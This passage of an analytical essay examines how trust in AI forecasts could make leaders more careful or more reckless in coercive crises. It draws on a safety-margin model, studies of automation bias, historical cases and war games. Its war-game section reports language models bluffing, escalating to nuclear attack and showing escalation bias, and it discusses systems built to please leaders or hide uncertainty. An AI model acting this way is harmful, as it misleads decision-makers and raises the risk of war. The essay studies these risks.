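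The institute recommended presenting this information in layers. Every reader would get a plain-language assessment, and those with the relevant expertise could ask for details of the system's performance and limitations. The institute also proposed training for analysts and decision-makers, short optional briefings before high-stakes meetings, and formal accreditation of AI systems. The study did not test in an experiment whether these measures would improve ministers' decisions.

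Experiments with other users suggest that the wording of AI advice affects how much people rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions with or without the help of an AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, though they still relied on some wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Intelligence reports are usually impersonal, so they may benefit less from expressions of doubt. Such expressions also help only if the system uses them when it is more likely to be wrong.

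Explanations of AI advice can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make people think critically about the advice and verify it independently.

Asking users to commit to an answer before they see the machine's can prompt independent thought. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other *cognitive forcing* methods, including making people wait for the advice or ask for it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. The aircraft test also asked for an answer first, so it may understate automation bias among officials who see the machine's answer before forming their own.

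Algorithm aversion needs different remedies. In a later study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. An agency could let analysts make small changes to AI forecasts, record the changes, and later check whether they improved the forecasts.

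Users may not choose the tools that serve them best. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice, and Rathje's participants preferred the chatbot that made them overconfident. If an agency chose its AI tools by asking analysts which ones they liked, it could end up with those most likely to mislead them.

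## Would trusted AI forecasts make leaders more careful or more demanding?

A more accurate forecast of the most a target will concede lets a leader demand more without raising the risk of war. But if the leader's trust in the forecast rises faster than its accuracy, the leader will more often demand more than the target will concede. Whether AI makes leaders more careful or more demanding therefore depends on whether accuracy or trust rises faster.

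### The safety margin

The two-type example gave the coercer only two sensible demands, but in the next illustration the concession limit can take any value. The coercer's estimate of the limit is 100 units higher than what it expects to get by fighting. The estimate is off by a random amount that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the *error* is its standard deviation. With an error of 10, the true limit lies within 10 units of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

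To allow for the error, the coercer demands the estimate minus a margin, *m*. If the target accepts, the coercer gains 100 − *m* more than it would by fighting. If the true limit is below the demand, the target refuses, war follows, and the coercer gains nothing extra. Φ is the normal cumulative probability, so Φ(1), for example, is about 84 per cent. The leader chooses *m* to maximise

(100 − *m*) × Φ(*m* / believed error)

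but the actual risk of war is

1 − Φ(*m* / true error)

| True error | Believed error | Margin | Risk of war | Average gain over fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15.9 | 6% | 79 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.0 | 16% | 76 |
| 5 | 10 | 15.9 | under 0.1% | 84 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.0 | 2% | 88 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 6% | 87 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 12% | 83 |

Suppose a leader correctly believes that the error is 10, then adopts an AI system that halves it to 5. If the leader knows the error is now 5, the demand rises by about 6 units, but the risk of war still falls from 6 to 2 per cent. If the leader thinks the error is 2.5, the risk rises to 12 per cent instead. The risk stays at 6 per cent if the leader believes the error is about 3.7.

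The effect of better forecasts also depends on how overconfident the leader was to begin with. A leader who believes that an error of 10 is only 5 faces a 16 per cent risk of war. If a better system halves both the actual and the believed error, the leader still underestimates the error by half, but the risk falls to 12 per cent.

A leader who believes the error is 2.5 may see results that seem to confirm that belief. The leader expects one refusal in 100 demands and gets about 12, but still has a 52 per cent chance of seeing five demands in a row succeed. The leader's average gain also rises, from 79 before the system arrived to 83. Ignoring the improvement would have brought a gain of 84, and judging it correctly 88, but the leader cannot observe either outcome. These gains do not include the target's losses in the additional wars.

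Trust can also lag behind accuracy. Horowitz (2026) describes how "trust gaps" can open as a technology improves. In the illustration, such a gap reduces the coercer's gains somewhat but almost eliminates war.

A defender can make a similar mistake. Suppose the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, calling up the reserves costs 5, and an attack on an unprepared country costs 100. If a system gives timely warning of 60 per cent of attacks, waiting for its warning costs 8.6 on average, so leaders do better to mobilise in every crisis, at a cost of 5. A new system catches 75 per cent, but leaders believe it catches 95. They expect waiting to cost about 2, so they don't mobilise until it warns them. Waiting actually costs 5.75, and an attack catches the country unprepared in 5 per cent of crises. With the worse system, they would have mobilised every time.

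### How AI could restrain a leader

An AI adviser could challenge a leader's assumptions. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a workshop in which experts on technology and the region discussed a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They suggest that AI could argue against the preferred strategy or check that leaders have considered the main alternatives. It could also keep leaders from fixating on the first option they hear.

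Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts questioned the advice of a hypothetical AI assistant. They immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that this could slow decisions, which is dangerous if a rival is moving quickly. But a leader about to issue an ultimatum may benefit from the delay.

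Repeated simulations could also show leaders how many ways a war might go. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, the researcher Leo Keay describes running language models through hundreds of versions of future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan. Decisive victories were rare, and most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or further bargaining after severe damage. He argues that such simulations are useful for mapping possible paths, since they are unlikely to give leaders reliable predictions. A leader who expects a quick war would at least have to explain why the real war would differ from most of the simulated ones.

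Keay reports that his tabletop exercises with people and the simulations led to similar conclusions about when leaders would first use nuclear weapons. However, he had built insights from human exercises into the simulations, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

Leaders are less likely to misread a stated probability than a phrase such as "fair chance", and an agency that scores its past forecasts can tell them how far to trust the next one. In the illustration, this would bring the believed error closer to the true error. The scored forecasts have to cover similar crises, however, because an agency can score well on ordinary questions and still predict poorly how threatened governments behave.

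A single success is weaker evidence of reliability than a track record. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention reports that a commercial system made by Rhombus Power predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Israel's leaders also drew too much confidence from one success, in May 1973. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend that analysts compare the outputs of several models as data points instead of treating any of them as finished intelligence.

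*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also raises the possibility that much more advanced AI might help states make binding commitments. Such commitments could matter more than a better forecast to a target that would accept today's demand but fears another one next year. No current forecasting tool offers this capability.

### How AI could embolden a leader

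A probability can look more precise than it is. The Irregular Warfare Center warns that if an AI war game favours a pre-emptive strike in six of ten simulations, planners will use that figure to assess real threats. With only ten runs, the simulation's long-run rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. A thousand runs would narrow this to within about 3 percentage points, but they would still measure only the simulation. If the simulated rival is more timid than the real one, more runs will make planners more confident in a wrong estimate.

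Agencies that use the same model may share its errors. Suppose four agencies each estimate the target's limit with an error of 10. The average of the four has an error of 5 if their errors are independent, but it is no better than a single estimate if all four rely on one model and make the same mistake. In that case, a leader who wrongly assumes their errors are independent will cut the margin from 16 to 10, and the risk of war will rise from 6 to 16 per cent.

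Using different models may not remove bias, because they may share it. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports a test of eight language models. They differed in how readily they chose to escalate, but all eight recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. Developers have since replaced Gemini 1.5 and other models in the test, so newer ones may not have the same bias.

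Analysts might also hesitate to contradict an AI with a strong reputation, especially when time is short. One of Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts compared having an AI at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the agency with the best system could gain influence over the others, and that the Defense Department has the money to build it. That may matter because Schub expects leaders to be more overconfident when they hear little from diplomats.

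The loss could become permanent. The Australian National University's policy report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025) warns that automation bias can make decision-makers less likely to use and maintain their own expertise. If a government's specialists stop making their own forecasts, it will have fewer people who can notice when the AI's forecasts are wrong.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that confidence in a new technology can encourage states to strike first or start an offensive. She thinks people are most likely to overrate a technology when they have no good options, or when it supports what they already wanted to do. AI adds to the danger because developers often design it to inspire confidence, and its output can understate or hide uncertainty.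 Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence, International Security, and the Risk of War* warns that aggressors often expect new technology to help them win quickly and fairly easily.

Schneider's main evidence comes from a war game about hacking, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023). The 580 participants played in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could stop the rival from launching nuclear attacks, some learned that the rival might have such a weapon, some faced both conditions, and some faced neither.

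In the more intense of two crises, 21 per cent of the teams that had the weapon but were not vulnerable used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent of the teams that had the weapon and were vulnerable. No other teams used nuclear weapons in that crisis. The vulnerable teams often became more cautious, although the instructions described their vulnerability in nearly the same words as the weapon.

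The instructions said the weapon had a "high probability of success", so part of the players' confidence was reasonable. Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, too few for precise comparisons. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon still included it in their plans for the second crisis, which is better evidence of overconfidence. But the players trusted a weapon rather than a forecast, so the game can't show that they would have trusted an AI's prediction in the same way.

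Authoritarian leaders may be especially vulnerable to overconfidence in AI forecasts. Schneider expects those who distrust their officers to turn to loyal AI systems that support the policies they already favour. McDermott points out that such leaders surround themselves with loyalists instead of competent technical experts, so they may have nobody willing or able to explain a system's limits.

Both sides in a crisis may use AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that states could reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, and go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning. A rival that uses AI could also be harder to predict. When Chivvis and Kavanagh told their experts that China had given an AI system control over its decisions, the experts struggled to tell whether China's moves were intentional.

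### War games with AI players and advisers

In the most detailed recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next move before choosing its own. Payne scored moves on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, the models' predictions were off by an average of 85 to 149 points, which he considers generally accurate.

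Some predictions failed badly in games with a deadline. The model GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out, and Gemini 3 Flash predicted that this would continue. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack, which a simulated accident then turned into all-out war. In another, Gemini's analysis included the possibility that earlier false alarms were hiding a real strike, but it still predicted only a threat. Israeli analysts had similarly come to expect false alarms after Egyptian exercises and earlier SIM-card activations in Gaza.

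Only 12 of Payne's games had deadlines, and the models were predicting other models, not people. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadlines may not have caused all of the errors. Still, the games show how a forecaster with a good average record can fail when a rival's incentives change. An ultimatum also changes a rival's incentives, and usually sets a deadline.

Two other studies raise doubts about whether AI can represent different kinds of rival. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared national security experts with teams simulated by AI models in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. A forecaster with that weakness would struggle to tell a rival that would resist from one that would give in. NSI's *Playing the Adversary*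 (2026), a report on a NATO-themed Arctic defense war game, found that an AI adversary could behave too rationally and give too little weight to a leader's psychology and a government's domestic incentives. Those factors were central to the decisions of Sadat, Sinwar and Iran's leaders.

Whether AI players escalate also depends on how researchers set them up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple interventions substantially reduced escalation in a war game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), two AI-controlled nuclear states in a border crisis at first did not escalate the way League and Dawson expected from earlier studies. A government can't assume that AI advice will be generally aggressive or generally cautious.

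Studies of people with AI support have found smaller effects than Schneider's argument might suggest. In two crisis simulations described by the VCU Wilder School, the researcher Christopher Whyte compared military and policy professionals who had no AI, AI as an aid, or AI with the authority to decide. Participants with AI as an aid behaved much as people do in traditional crises. When the AI was in charge, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. In crisis simulations for CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, varying the states' AI capabilities had no observable effect on the players' strategies.

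These results count against a simple claim that AI makes leaders reckless. They don't settle whether it makes leaders more demanding, because a player can demand more while keeping the same general strategy, such as threatening sanctions. None of these studies was designed to test whether leaders shrink their margins when they have an AI forecast.

### What a good forecast could have changed

Judging what AI could have done in earlier crises requires some guesswork, because current models have learned how those crises ended. The table assumes a good forecast based only on information the government could have obtained at the time.

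| Case | What leaders had | What a good forecast could have changed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1941 | A poor estimate of Soviet reserves | Preparations for a longer war | Hitler's aims did not depend on the estimate |
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Many accurate warnings, with some false ones | An earlier alert | Stalin rejected reports that contradicted him |
| Israel, 1973 | A reassuring estimate that they trusted | A partial call-up days earlier | Leaders wrongly believed the listening devices were on |
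| Iraq, 2003 | A confident estimate that was wrong | More time for inspections | Some leaders may have wanted war anyway |
| Israel, 2023 | Hamas's plan and several warnings | More troops on the border | Senior officers believed Hamas was deterred |
| Iran, 2026 | A sound American forecast about regime change, but poor ones about retaliation | Stronger defences in the Gulf | Trump could choose between conflicting forecasts |

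Israel in 1973 is the strongest case for AI forecasts, because its leaders relied on intelligence estimates and had a useful response available. Under the earlier 5 per cent threshold, a forecast of even an 8 per cent chance of war would have justified calling up reserves. But an AI system that recorded the silent lines without knowing that the listening devices were off would have made the same mistake as Dayan and Meir's other colleagues.

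In 2023, a system that kept the 2018 and 2022 versions of Jericho Wall together might have shown officers how long Hamas had been developing the idea. But senior officials had ignored written warnings from the devil's advocate unit, and they might have ignored a machine's warning too.

For Iraq, the most valuable forecast would have been a lower probability that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction, which might have persuaded leaders to give the inspectors more time. A better estimate of how much he was willing to concede would have helped less, because he had no such weapons to hand over.

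Stalin, by contrast, needed to trust his intelligence services more and his own reasoning less in 1941. He would have called an AI forecast from Fitin's office disinformation, as he had earlier reports, while a system built to please him would have confirmed his belief that Hitler was about to negotiate.

In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal describes asking Claude for a memo to the president using only public material available by 26 February 2026, two days before the Iran war. The memo gave a 10 to 15 per cent chance of a rapid collapse, a 40 to 50 per cent chance of a prolonged regional war, and a 35 to 45 per cent chance of a stalemate with hardliners in control. It predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz and attack Gulf states, which many experts had not expected.

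De Waal wrote the prompt after the attack and asked specifically about killing the supreme leader and about retaliation. He checked that the memo's sources were dated before the deadline, but the model could still have learned about later events in some other way. The forecasts would also be hard to score because two of the scenarios came partly true. The war spread across the region and then reached a stalemate under a hardline leader.

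Even a genuine forecast of this kind might not have stopped the attack. The National Intelligence Council had already judged regime change unlikely, and Trump had a more hopeful Israeli plan to consider. The memo would have been most useful as a reason to move missile defences to the Gulf before the war, which a leader could have done without giving up the plan to attack.

More AI systems could make it easier for a leader to find a welcome forecast. Suppose five systems each estimate the target's limit with an independent error of 10. The leader keeps the proper margin of 16 but always uses the highest of the five estimates. The risk of war rises from 6 to 25 per cent, although every system reports its estimate truthfully and the leader has judged each one's accuracy correctly.

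### Testing the effect on demands

A government could start by recording its AI forecasts before crises begin. Each entry would include the version of the AI system, the information it used, the probability it gave and the leader's own estimate before seeing the forecast. The government would later add what the leader demanded or prepared and what the rival did. Sealing the entries at the time would prevent the problem with de Waal's memo, and including crises in which the leader demanded nothing would show whether the forecasts ever encouraged restraint. Friedman's survey for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* shows that researchers can collect and score tens of thousands of officials' judgements.

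The log would rarely reveal the concession limit itself. If the target accepts a demand, its limit was at least that high. A refusal suggests the limit was lower, though the target may have been bluffing. Progress would also be slow because coercive episodes are rare.

War games could produce an answer sooner. Every player would face the same rival, with the same history and the same estimate of the most it would concede, and the organisers would vary only how confident the AI system appears. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses this approach with AI players. It keeps nine rounds of an imaginary crisis the same and varies only the language in which the model makes its final decision, so any difference in the decisions must come from the language.

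One group of officials might learn that the estimate has an error of 10, and another that it has an error of 5. Other groups could receive the same estimate from a human analyst, as in the aircraft test by Kahn and colleagues. The displayed error should be wrong in some rounds, to test whether the officials notice.

The main outcome measured would be the size of the demand. If officials reason like the leader in the illustration, halving the displayed error should raise their demands by about 6 units. If demands typically vary by 15 units between teams, detecting this difference reliably would take about 100 teams in each group. Schneider's game had 115 teams in total, so it might be more practical to start with individual players.

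Organisers should ask officials to state their demand before and after they see the forecast. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses a similar design, in which people acting as city managers make a forecast, receive advice from an AI or a person, and then submit a final forecast. An official who plans to demand 80, sees an estimate of 100 and then demands 95 has moved three-quarters of the way to the estimate and cut the margin below it from 20 to 5.

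Two additions to a war game would test some of the less direct harms. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) measured people's confidence before, during and after they worked with an AI that displayed its own confidence. The game could likewise include a later crisis without the AI, to see whether officials remain overconfident. It could also give one adviser on each team private evidence that the forecast is wrong, and compare how often that adviser speaks up when the forecast comes from a machine and when it comes from a person.
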